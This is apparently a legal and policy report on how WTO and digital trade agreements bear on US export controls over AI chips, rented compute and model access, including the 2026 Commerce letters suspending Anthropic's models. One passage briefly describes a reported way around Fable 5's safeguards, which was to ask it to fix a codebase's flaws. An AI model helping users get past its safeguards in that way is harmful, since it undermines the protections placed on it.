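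Article VI concerns how officials run a licensing system. In listed sectors, they must administer general measures in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner". Any affected service supplier must also be able to obtain prompt review of a decision. US law exempts BIS decisions from most ordinary court review, but applicants can appeal within BIS. An internal appeal satisfies Article VI if it is objective and impartial in practice. A Malaysian operator that is refused a licence could test whether the BIS appeal meets that standard. China's existing claim under Article VI does not cover rented compute.

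### Goods rules, services rules or both?

The United States might argue that the November rule is about a service, so the GATT's stricter rules on exports should not apply. Canada tried a similar defence in *Canada – Periodicals* (1997). It had taxed the advertising in certain magazines and argued that advertising was a service, for which it had made no GATS commitments. The United States brought the case and won. The Appellate Body held that obligations under the GATT and the GATS can coexist and that neither overrides the other.

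In *EC – Bananas III*, also from 1997, the European Communities had distributed banana import licences in ways that favoured some trading companies over others. The licences were for a good, but they also affected competition between wholesalers, who supply a service, so the Appellate Body reviewed them under both agreements. The November rule is a close parallel, since BIS decides whether to license a good partly based on the service a data centre will use it to provide.

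A complainant still has to prove the effect on services. In *Canada – Autos* (2000), the Appellate Body rejected part of a GATS finding because the panel had not examined how an import duty exemption affected wholesalers. Proof should be easier here, because the BIS licensing test includes the service.

Both licence requirements are probably restrictions under Article XI of the GATT, because officials may refuse the licence. The requirement for the five countries also discriminates openly by destination, so a claim against it under Article I would be strong. The data-centre control applies equally to a site in Japan and one in Malaysia, but it discriminates by the tenant's nationality, which Article I does not clearly forbid.

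China may therefore have the weakest claim, although the control is aimed at its companies. Under the GATT, it would have to explain how a chip bound for Malaysia concerns its trade, and under the GATS, it would have to present its companies as suppliers rather than customers. Malaysia could bring a stronger case under either agreement. But it would have to challenge the United States, which decides whether Malaysian data centres receive more chips and could still block the ruling by appealing.

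### Does renting to a company supply an army?

The GATS has a security exception, Article XIV *bis*, which closely follows the GATT's. The part on military supply covers services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". A government must inform the other members "to the fullest extent possible" when it uses the exception, which the GATT's version does not require.

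The exception fits a refusal to rent chips to a military laboratory or its contractor. To justify refusing Chinese companies in general, the United States would again have to rely on the word "indirectly". BIS argues that rented chips can be used to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Those are real military uses, but they do not show that an ordinary commercial customer is renting chips on an army's behalf.

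Renting also gives a government options that it loses once a chip goes to China. The operator keeps the hardware, can check who is paying and can cut off a tenant that breaks the rules. China could argue that customer checks would be enough. The United States could reply that by the time an operator discovers a military use, the tenant may have trained a model and downloaded the weights, which no one can take back. That reply is strong for training but weaker for tenants that only run existing models, because they lose access when the operator cuts them off.

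The American defence is stronger because BIS lets rentals below the threshold continue, exempts a use it considers harmless and reviews the rest case by case without presuming that it will refuse them. The five-country requirement is harder to defend as a control on military supply, because it also covers buyers such as a Brazilian hospital with no Chinese tenant. The United States would have to show that the risk of diversion in those countries justifies checking every foreign-owned buyer.

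### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may let BIS regulate rented computing power directly. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the export control statute, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for a rental even when nobody ships a chip. The House of Representatives had passed the bill by 12 November 2026, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026). On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still described it as one of the measures "on the way". Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

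The bill would matter most for data centres inside the United States. BIS describes the November control as applying to overseas sites, and a chip that an American company installs in the United States has not been exported. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the rule, but the bill would let BIS restrict such rentals.

Controlling the service directly would also be easier to defend under trade law. If BIS required a licence for the rental but not for the chip, Article XI of the GATT would not apply, because no export of a good would be restricted. A complainant would have to rely on the GATS, which is looser. The change would help less with foreign data centres. A licence requirement for a Malaysian company's rentals would still burden a foreign service supplier, and Malaysia could object that the United States was regulating trade between two other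 countries.

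## How do trade rules treat AI models and other digital goods?

A company in Brazil could obtain an American AI model by receiving a drive that holds the weights, downloading the same file, or paying to send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Only the drive is clearly a good. If the download or the paid access is also a good, the GATT's ban on export restrictions applies when the American government withholds it. If it is a service, the company has far less protection.

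### Good, service or neither?

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that classifying generative AI as goods in general is "legally and strategically untenable". It treats generative AI as a service and looks for conflicts between national AI laws and the GATS. It also calls the classification a "strategic choice" because it determines which rules a government has to follow.

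The services view fits paid access well, since the user gets answers made to order and never holds the model. It fits a downloaded weights file less well, because the buyer can store, copy and run the file without the developer's help, as if it had come on a drive. If the drive is a good and the download is a service, two buyers with identical files have different rights.

Edwin Vanderbruggen, a tax lawyer, is more open to treating transmissions as goods. In the World Trade Institute's *WTO Moratorium for Tariffs on Electronic Transmissions from Nostalgia to Pragmatism* (2026), he argues that data packets travel as electronic impulses and so have a physical side, which customs law could treat as an importable good. On this view, a downloaded book might be a good, a service or a hybrid. But the same argument would also make a phone call to a foreign lawyer a good, since the call consists of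 electronic impulses too. A better argument for treating downloads as goods is that the buyer ends up with the same thing as if it had been delivered on a drive.

Governments also disagree. In 2018 Indonesia created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically but set the duty at zero, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026). The European Union has long held that electronic transmissions can be services, which are not subject to customs duties. Other governments think sorting transmissions into goods, services and intellectual property is unworkable and would invite protectionism.

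The closest WTO precedent favours treating digital products as services. In *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), which the United States brought and won, the Appellate Body held that China's services commitment on distributing sound recordings included distribution over the internet. But it was interpreting only China's commitments, and it did not decide whether a music file can also be a good.

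Classifying models as goods would therefore be better for the Brazilian company. It would also let the Brazilian government charge an import duty, up to any limit in its tariff schedule. The United States wants its models to enter other countries duty-free and wants to be able to withhold them, and classifying models as services serves both aims.

### The promise not to charge duties

WTO members put off the classification question and agreed only about duties. In May 1998 ministers declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Members had to renew this e-commerce moratorium about every two years. It was not part of any agreement that WTO panels enforce, so a member could not bring a case merely because another had broken it. No member broke it, but Jose thinks this was probably due more to the practical difficulty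 of charging such duties than to the promise.

The ministers never defined "electronic transmissions", and three main readings developed. They would give different results for AI:

| Reading of the moratorium | Duty on a downloaded weights file | Duty on paid access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: only the signal is duty-free, not its content | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intermediate: duty-free treatment covers products that could also come in physical form | Forbidden, because the file could come on a drive | Not covered, because access is a service |
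| Broad: the signal and all its content are duty-free | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Indonesia relied on the narrow reading to defend its tariff heading. Supporters of the broad reading, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, replied that almost all the value of a transmission is in its content, so a ban that covered only the signal would mean little. India, South Africa and Türkiye had promised to open only some of their services markets, and feared that other members would use a broad or permanent ban to argue that the three had opened more.

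The members also disagreed about revenue. The promise cost governments little in 1998, when companies delivered few products online. As books, films and software moved to the internet, governments stopped collecting the duties they had charged on discs and paper. Jose considers this a smaller part of the dispute than the revenue that governments have never collected but would like to collect from foreign digital services. Poorer countries depend more on customs duties than rich ones do, and many have weak systems for collecting other taxes. Some also want duties to protect young digital companies from large foreign rivals.

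Opponents of duties argue that the revenue would be small and that a consumption tax would raise it more cheaply. Cambodia, which Vanderbruggen uses as an example, imported $568 million of digital products in 2023. A 10 per cent duty on all of them would raise at most about $57 million, and less if buyers cut back. Cambodia already charges 10 per cent value-added tax on digital supplies, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft collect it from customers there. This is a good answer to the revenue argument, but value-added tax doesn't protect local suppliers from foreign competition, because it falls on them too.

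A customs duty on AI would be particularly hard to administer. If an American company trains a model in Texas and serves it to a Cambodian bank from Singapore, Cambodian customs officers would have to decide where the model's answers come from, what each is worth and when it enters the country. The digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area already raises the problem of origin. It bans duties on digital products from other member states, so a government that wanted to tax products from non-member countries would need a way to tell where each product originated.

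### How the moratorium lapsed

The moratorium had lapsed twice before, when conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 broke down over other issues, and members later renewed it. By 2022 members disagreed about the moratorium itself. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block the renewal, and members renewed it only with an end date. In 2024 they extended it for what was meant to be the last time, until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

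The next conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States and several co-sponsors had proposed a permanent ban on duties with a broad definition. During the talks, the United States lowered its request to an extension until the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) claims that 164 members had agreed to the 2030 date and that the other two preferred to let the moratorium lapse. The second claim is unfair, since Jose records that Brazil and Türkiye also wanted an extension but disagreed about its length. The members did not reach an agreement, so the moratorium ended.

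Negotiations then moved to the WTO's General Council, where all members meet between conferences. In May, Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the Council's two-day meeting in October still ended without a decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. No renewal was publicly known by early December.

Some governments have renewed the promise in smaller groups. Twenty-three WTO members agreed not to charge duties on each other's electronic transmissions, including their content, from 8 May 2026. Several regional trade agreements contain similar bans, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in March that dozens of countries had promised not to tax American transmissions. Jose does not expect a rush of new duties. The lapse has mainly replaced a vague promise among all WTO members with several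 clearer promises among some of them.

### The Electronic Commerce Agreement

The largest of these groups has a full treaty, the Electronic Commerce Agreement. Some 92 WTO members took part in negotiating it, and on 28 March 2026, during the Yaoundé talks, 67 of them announced a plan to apply it through interim arrangements. Article 11 bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between the parties. The ban covers content as well as the signal, so a party could not charge duty on a weights file or a model's answers from another party. The parties expect the ban to be permanent.

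The participants want to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which covers agreements that bind only some members. This would make it part of WTO law, but it requires a consensus of all WTO members, which the participants have not obtained. Until they do, a party that broke the duty ban would not face a WTO panel or WTO-authorised retaliation for it.

At the General Council on 14 and 15 July, WTO members argued over whether the agreement could use WTO staff and offices in the meantime. Pakistan, which had no objection to the content, complained that nobody had consulted the wider membership before the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to act as depositary (the official who receives the parties' ratifications), or about the Secretariat's planned help with the agreement, including in disputes. India asked what the institutional basis for the arrangements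 was. Brazil and the United States also questioned the agreement's status, and the American delegation said it "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

China and Singapore defended the arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala argued that international law allowed her to certify the text and that no WTO rule prevented it, but she urged the participants to settle the matter with the other members. The group's coordinators circulated written replies to India's questions on 24 September.

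In the same press release that blamed Brazil and Türkiye, the United States invited every trading partner to join a separate agreement on duty bans, so it was not objecting to the bans themselves. Its objections to this treaty go back to at least 2024, when it declined to endorse the text the negotiators published and said that the text needed more work, including on the security exception. The wording of that exception matters to a government that withholds chips and models on security grounds.

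### What a duty ban leaves out

A ban on customs duties limits what the importing government may charge for a digital product, but the exporting government can still block its export, just as it can refuse a licence for a chip that would enter the importing country duty-free.

Neither the moratorium nor the duty ban in the Electronic Commerce Agreement contains anything like the GATT's ban on export restrictions. Suppose an Indonesian bank pays an American developer $1 million a year to use a model. A duty ban would save the bank $100,000 a year if Indonesia would otherwise charge a 10 per cent duty. But if the United States required an export licence and refused to grant one, the bank would lose access to the model without any government breaking the duty ban. This would be true even if "duties" included charges on exports, because refusing a licence is not a charge.

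Greer said at Yaoundé that extending the moratorium was "the right thing for innovation and the digital economy". Less than three months later, the Commerce Department cut foreign users off from two of the most advanced American models. Even if the moratorium had still been in force, it would not have given those users grounds for complaint.

### The control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its first control on AI models in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to any country. BIS explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted developers to store such weights abroad only under strict security.

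It chose to control the weights because they are the costly part of a model. The architecture and supporting code are often public, and a competitor can usually work out the rest more easily than it can train new weights. Anyone who stole the weights would also get the benefit of a training run that needed thousands of advanced chips, and a control on chips alone would not have prevented that.

BIS gave the weights the control-list number 4E091. The E stands for technology, although the same rule describes AI models as software programs, and software has the letter D. The deemed export rule covers technology but not finished programs, so this classification could have required American developers to get licences for some of their own foreign staff.

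The control also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* includes a foreign direct product rule for weights produced abroad, so training a model in a foreign data centre would not necessarily have avoided the licence requirement.

None of this took effect in practice. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule deleted it. Commerce therefore had no working control on models in June 2026, when it decided that it urgently needed one.

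### The letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its licence requirement for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in three letters over 18 days:

| Date in 2026 | Effect of the letter |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic needs a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees |
| 26 June | No licence needed to provide Mythos 5 to listed partners and their foreign staff, or to Anthropic's foreign staff |
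| 30 June | No licence needed for either model |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the first letter as 5:21 p.m. in Washington and says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The two accounts are compatible because the letter could have named these users without describing what they might do.

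Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The second letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said a licence was "no longer required" for exports of either model, including deemed exports.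 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Commerce often sends private letters of this kind, usually to stop a company from dealing with particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Its legal basis was also an awkward fit. Mayer Brown identifies two powers that the letter cited:

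- A 2018 statute lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A BIS regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

The regulation's explanation for requiring a licence fits users in China much better than it fits a hospital in Canada. The regulation also concerns exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS long considered it an export to let a foreigner download a program, but not to let them use it remotely.

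The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a way round this problem, which the Harvard Law Review discusses. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, as detailed instructions for building a missile part would. This theory could justify requiring a licence for particular answers, but it does not support a letter that covered everything from translating a menu to all other uses of the models.

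The government could have used sanctions law instead. That law already covers some cloud services for Russia, so it does not depend on calling access an export. But Congress has barred the president from using it against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce asking it to list every legal authority it had relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, so the court may never decide whether Commerce's own letter was lawful. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

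### Would withholding a model breach WTO rules?

The first letter treated every foreign country alike, so no WTO member could complain that the United States had favoured another. The most-favoured-nation rule, a strong argument against licences aimed at China, would therefore have been of little use. A complainant would have had to rely on Article XI of the GATT, which would have required proving that access to a model is a good.

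That would be hard, for the same reasons that make the services view convincing for paid access. A letter that stopped a developer from sending weights abroad would be easier to challenge, particularly if the developer normally shipped them on drives. The United States therefore has more freedom under trade law to block the use of a model than to block its sale, although its own export law has traditionally given it more power over sales than over use.

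If a panel did treat access as a good, Washington would have to rely on the security exception. A ban on all foreigners is hard to present as a control on supplies to a foreign army, because most of the users were businesses, many in allied countries. The government could reply that Anthropic had no quick way to tell users apart. That argument might justify a short emergency ban, but it would weaken as the company improved its checks.

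Governments can also restrict a model without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. For goods, such a request can breach Article XI, as the 1988 ruling on Japanese chip exports shows, but no equivalent ban covers services.

### Published weights

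Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), software that its developer has made freely available to the public generally no longer needs an export license, and the January 2025 control on AI models covered only closed ones. The Harvard Law Review piece suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception to challenge the June letter. That seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable but never received a copy of it.

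The exception has a practical basis as well as a legal one. Once the weights are online, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall them or see who is using them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after that point, but only at the right chokepoints.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published weights as one way for countries that depend on foreign AI to hedge against another sudden withdrawal. They also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, which trade agreements do not now provide. They point to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while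 the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times.

Because of the gap, a country relying on open models would have had weaker tools for cyber defence that summer, though still far better than none. The insurance also depends on foreign decisions, since most leading open models come from China. If a government forbade its companies to publish new models, other countries would have only the versions they had already copied.

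Those countries would also need chips to run the models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten H200s just to load the model. A buyer in Malaysia can download the weights freely but needs an American licence for the chips.

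## Do digital trade agreements limit how compute is governed?

The digital trade agreements Malaysia has signed offer little help to a Malaysian company that cannot get a licence for American chips. They go further than WTO rules in keeping data and software moving across borders, but most of their clauses restrain governments that host or import a service rather than governments that withhold one.

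Two agreements set the pattern for digital trade rules. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) binds Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru, Singapore, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, according to the UK government's *CPTPP Agreement Summary*. The United States helped negotiate its predecessor but withdrew in 2017. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) binds the three countries in its name.

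### The clauses and whom they bind

Most of the USMCA's digital trade commitments are in Chapter 19, available as the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023). Most of the CPTPP's are in Chapter 14, *Electronic Commerce*. Both agreements deal with encryption in annexes on technical rules for goods.

| Promise | USMCA | CPTPP | Government it mainly restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let businesses send information across borders | Article 19.11 | Article 14.11 | Sender's or recipient's |
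| Do not require local servers | Article 19.12 | Article 14.13 | Host's |
| Do not demand source code | Article 19.16 | Article 14.17 | Importer's |
| Do not demand encryption keys or a particular cipher | Article 12.C.2 | Annex 8-B | The one regulating manufacture, import, sale or use |
| Treat foreign digital products equally | Article 19.4 | Article 14.4 | Importer's |

The CPTPP and the USMCA differ in ways that matter for AI. A CPTPP member can require local servers if this serves a legitimate public policy objective and goes no further than the objective requires. The USMCA's ban on local server requirements has no such exception of its own. The USMCA also protects algorithms, while the CPTPP protects only the source code of mass-market software that isn't used for critical infrastructure.

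Neither source-code clause clearly protects model weights. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and protects it only as expressed in source code. Weights are produced by training, not written as code. A government that demanded a copy of the weights before allowing a model's sale could therefore argue that Article 19.16 did not apply.

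Newer agreements mostly repeat these promises. South Korea and Singapore agreed to replace their e-commerce chapter with one on the "digital economy", and the draft from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry uses the USMCA's definition of algorithms. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, between Chile, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea, covers data flows (Article 4.3), server location (4.4), encryption (3.4) and equal treatment (3.3). It has no source-code clause, and its members cannot bring a formal dispute over any of those four articles. Members are also meant to work towards ethical frameworks for AI, but *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) notes that the agreement refers only vaguely to internationally recognised principles.

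Whether a trade agreement protects a company can depend on the company's nationality. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP covers software owned by "a person of another Party". Because the United States is not a party, Malaysia could demand the source code of Nvidia's chip software without breaching that article. An American company might still be able to use the clauses on data and servers through a subsidiary in Japan or Singapore.

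### When the government that withholds is bound

The data-flow clause in the USMCA can limit a government's ability to withhold a digital service. Under Article 19.11, no party may "prohibit or restrict the cross-border transfer of information" by electronic means if the transfer is for the business of a covered person, meaning an investor, an investment or a service supplier of one of the parties. The clause applies to transfers both into and out of a country.

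When the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a licensing letter in June 2026, a Canadian software company that had built Claude Fable 5 into its product was sending questions to the United States and receiving answers for its business. Canada could have argued under a digital trade agreement that the letter restricted a transfer of information. This claim would have been stronger than one under the GATT or the GATS, because Canada would not have had to prove that access to a model is a good or that the United States had favoured another country.

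National security would have been a stronger defence for the United States than arguing that it was regulating a service, which other chapters of the USMCA cover. Article 19.2 confirms that those chapters apply to electronic services, but it does not state that they replace the digital trade chapter.

The USMCA also forbids charges on the export of digital products sent electronically (Article 19.3). The United States therefore could not take a share of the price of a model downloaded by a Canadian customer, as it does for chips under its H200 arrangement. Chips are outside both clauses because they are neither information nor digital products.

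### A security exception without a list

The USMCA's security exception, Article 32.2, lets a party apply measures "that it considers necessary" for "the protection of its own essential security interests" (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions and General Provisions*, 2023). Unlike the GATT's exception, it does not list the categories of measures it covers. Article 29.2 of the CPTPP is almost identical (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Exceptions and General Provisions*).

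Article 32.2 of the USMCA, its security exception, does not require an emergency, the part of the WTO exception that panels have reviewed most closely. The United States lost the steel and Hong Kong cases because the panels found no emergency, and Canada could not make that argument under Article 32.2. A panel could still review whether the United States was acting in good faith and whether the interest it named was a security interest. Some older American agreements, including those with Peru and South Korea, have a footnote that requires a tribunal to accept the exception whenever a party invokes it. The USMCA has no such footnote, which is some evidence that its negotiators left room for limited review.

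The exception's wording matters more in the USMCA than at the WTO, because a government that loses before a USMCA panel can't block the ruling by appealing. The United States therefore has to rely on the exception itself in USMCA disputes. Other governments have kept the older formula. Article 24.2 of Australia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates, published by DFAT, repeats the GATT's list.

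The USMCA and the CPTPP also borrow three general exceptions from the GATS for their digital chapters. These cover measures necessary to protect public morals or order, to protect life or health, or to enforce laws, such as those on fraud, privacy and safety, that are consistent with the agreement. A panel decides whether a measure is necessary under these exceptions, whereas the security exception leaves that judgment to the government.

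### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would require exported American AI chips to have a way to check whether they have been diverted. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster led its introduction in the House on 15 May 2025, and Republican Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. That text includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Swedish site Techkoll reported in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) that both chambers still had to hold final votes.

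Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Secretary a year to impose the requirement on chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. The Secretary can choose the method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, lists the main options:

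- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips
- "pings", in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip
- other mechanisms that the Secretary approves.

A ping limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the secret key that identifies the chip.

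The industry disagrees about whether the tracking requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the location feature. Audits avoid that risk, but Rehman notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an operator might have time to hide missing or misused chips.

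Of the digital clauses, the one on encryption comes closest to applying to the act. The USMCA's annex on technology goods (International Trade Administration, 2023) bars governments from requiring suppliers to hand over a key or use a particular cipher as a condition of a product's "manufacture, sale, distribution, import, or use". The list omits export, so the United States could prescribe a cipher for chips exported to Mexico, but it would be more likely to breach the annex if it applied the same condition to resales inside Mexico. Commerce could avoid the problem by specifying what a mechanism must achieve and letting the manufacturer choose the cipher. Otherwise it would need the security exception.

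The data-flow clause limits restrictions on sending information, so it does not forbid the pings that the act requires. The clause could help Washington if Mexico banned location signals from leaving the country, because Mexico would have to justify the ban, perhaps on privacy or security grounds. If Mexico instead wanted to inspect the chip's software for a hidden off switch, Article 19.16 would let a regulator obtain source code for a specific investigation, but not demand it from every supplier as a condition of import.

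A country that required location reporting for all chips sold on its own market would face different rules, because the requirement would be a technical regulation for goods. Under Article 8.6 of the *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2018), a member cannot require that chips be tested in a laboratory on its own territory. BIS requires American laboratories to test the H200, but that requirement applies to exports, and the United States has not joined the CPTPP.

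The digital trade clauses give US trading partners a weak case against the Chip Security Act. A claim under the GATT's ban on export restrictions would be stronger, because the Act would bar the export of chips without an approved mechanism.

### Identifying foreign cloud customers

A government can also make cloud companies identify who rents their chips, much as banks have to identify account holders. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of monitoring and controlling computing power and rates customer identification as feasible in the near term, meaning it needs some engineering but no basic research. The main weakness of customer identification is that a customer turned away by one company can split the work among several others, possibly in different countries.

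A 2023 US executive order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The November 2026 BIS rule indirectly brings back part of the idea because operators must find out who owns their tenants.

If Congress required identification from foreign customers only, a Mexican start-up that refused to name its owners could not send its data to an American data centre. Mexico could call this a restriction under Article 19.11. The article has an exception for measures necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, and keeping chips away from foreign armies would surely be such an objective.

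A footnote makes this defence less certain. Under it, the exception does not cover a measure that treats data transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border", if this puts another party's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. The Mexican start-up would have to file documents that its American rival would not. Congress could remove this difference by requiring identification from every customer who uses more than a certain amount of computing power, wherever they are based. The CPTPP's data-flow clause has no such footnote, so Japan would have more freedom to check only foreign customers.

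Data storage rules are a separate issue. A law requiring companies to store customer records locally would conflict with the clause on servers, so a USMCA government would have to justify it under the security exception or the exceptions borrowed from the GATS. A CPTPP government could also use the clause's own public policy exception.

### Cloud services for public bodies

Some governments want public bodies to use cloud services that no foreign government can switch off. This is one aim of the European Union's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission's April 2025 plans for the act included more data centre capacity and a common policy on how public administrations buy cloud services.

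The Commission's own purchasing is one example of what "sovereign" can mean. In October 2025 it opened a tender worth up to €180 million and set eight sovereignty objectives for bidders, including who controls the supplier, which countries' laws could apply to the data and where the supplier gets its technology.

A requirement to use local cloud services would seem to breach the clause on servers, except in government procurement, which the USMCA and the CPTPP both exclude from their digital chapters. Australia's agreement with the United Arab Emirates (DFAT's *UAE CEPA Chapter 12 Digital Trade*) and Britain's with India (the UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12 Digital Trade*) also exclude it. The UK government's *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement Chapter 14 Digital Trade* exempts information held or processed on a government's behalf, which would cover most government cloud contracts.

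The EU belongs to neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP, so an American cloud company would have to rely on the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds both the EU and the United States. For the purchases a party has listed, Article IV requires it to treat other parties' suppliers no worse than its own and forbids it from discriminating against a locally established company because of foreign ownership.

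The EU has listed computer services, so reserving contracts for European-owned companies would probably breach Article IV, even if the excluded bidder were Amazon's European subsidiary. The security exception in Article III covers purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes", which fits a defence ministry's cloud much better than a public library's. Article III also allows measures necessary to protect public order or safety, and the EU could cite the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 to justify relying on this exception.

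Technical requirements would be easier to defend than a rule about who owns the supplier. A public body could require that it hold its own encryption keys, or that the service keep running even if a foreign government orders the supplier to stop. Any company could then bid, though an American one might be unable to promise to keep the service running against its own government's orders.

If the EU extended the rule to private banks and hospitals, the procurement exclusion would no longer apply. The EU has accepted bans on local-server requirements in agreements with the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, so it would have to justify the rule to those partners. The United States has no such agreement with the EU and would have to rely on the EU's GATS commitments on computer services.

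### Why Washington changed its position in 2023

The United States had long been the main advocate of these clauses, and in 2019 it proposed strong versions of them in the WTO's e-commerce talks. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for the proposals on data flows, server location and source code. It said that many countries were re-examining their approach to data and source code, and that it did not want to prejudge the debate at home through trade rules. Congress was then considering new laws on AI, privacy and the power of large technology companies.

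Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the decision. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, objected that it would help China. Both had a point, since the clauses would have restricted what Congress could require of foreign companies, and dropping them made it easier for other governments to put pressure on American companies. The Electronic Commerce Agreement that came out of the talks has no binding rules on any of the three subjects.

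The withdrawal did not change the obligations the United States already had under the USMCA. In 2026, the Trump administration seeks promises on data flows from other governments in bilateral deals, while insisting on its own freedom to restrict technology on security grounds.

In the review of the USMCA, American technology companies want to keep the digital chapter. Their trade association CCIA (2025) put exports of digitally enabled services to Canada and Mexico at about $75 billion in 2024, up 18 per cent since 2022. Another industry group, CTA, specifically defends the bans on forced disclosure of source code, encryption keys and algorithms.

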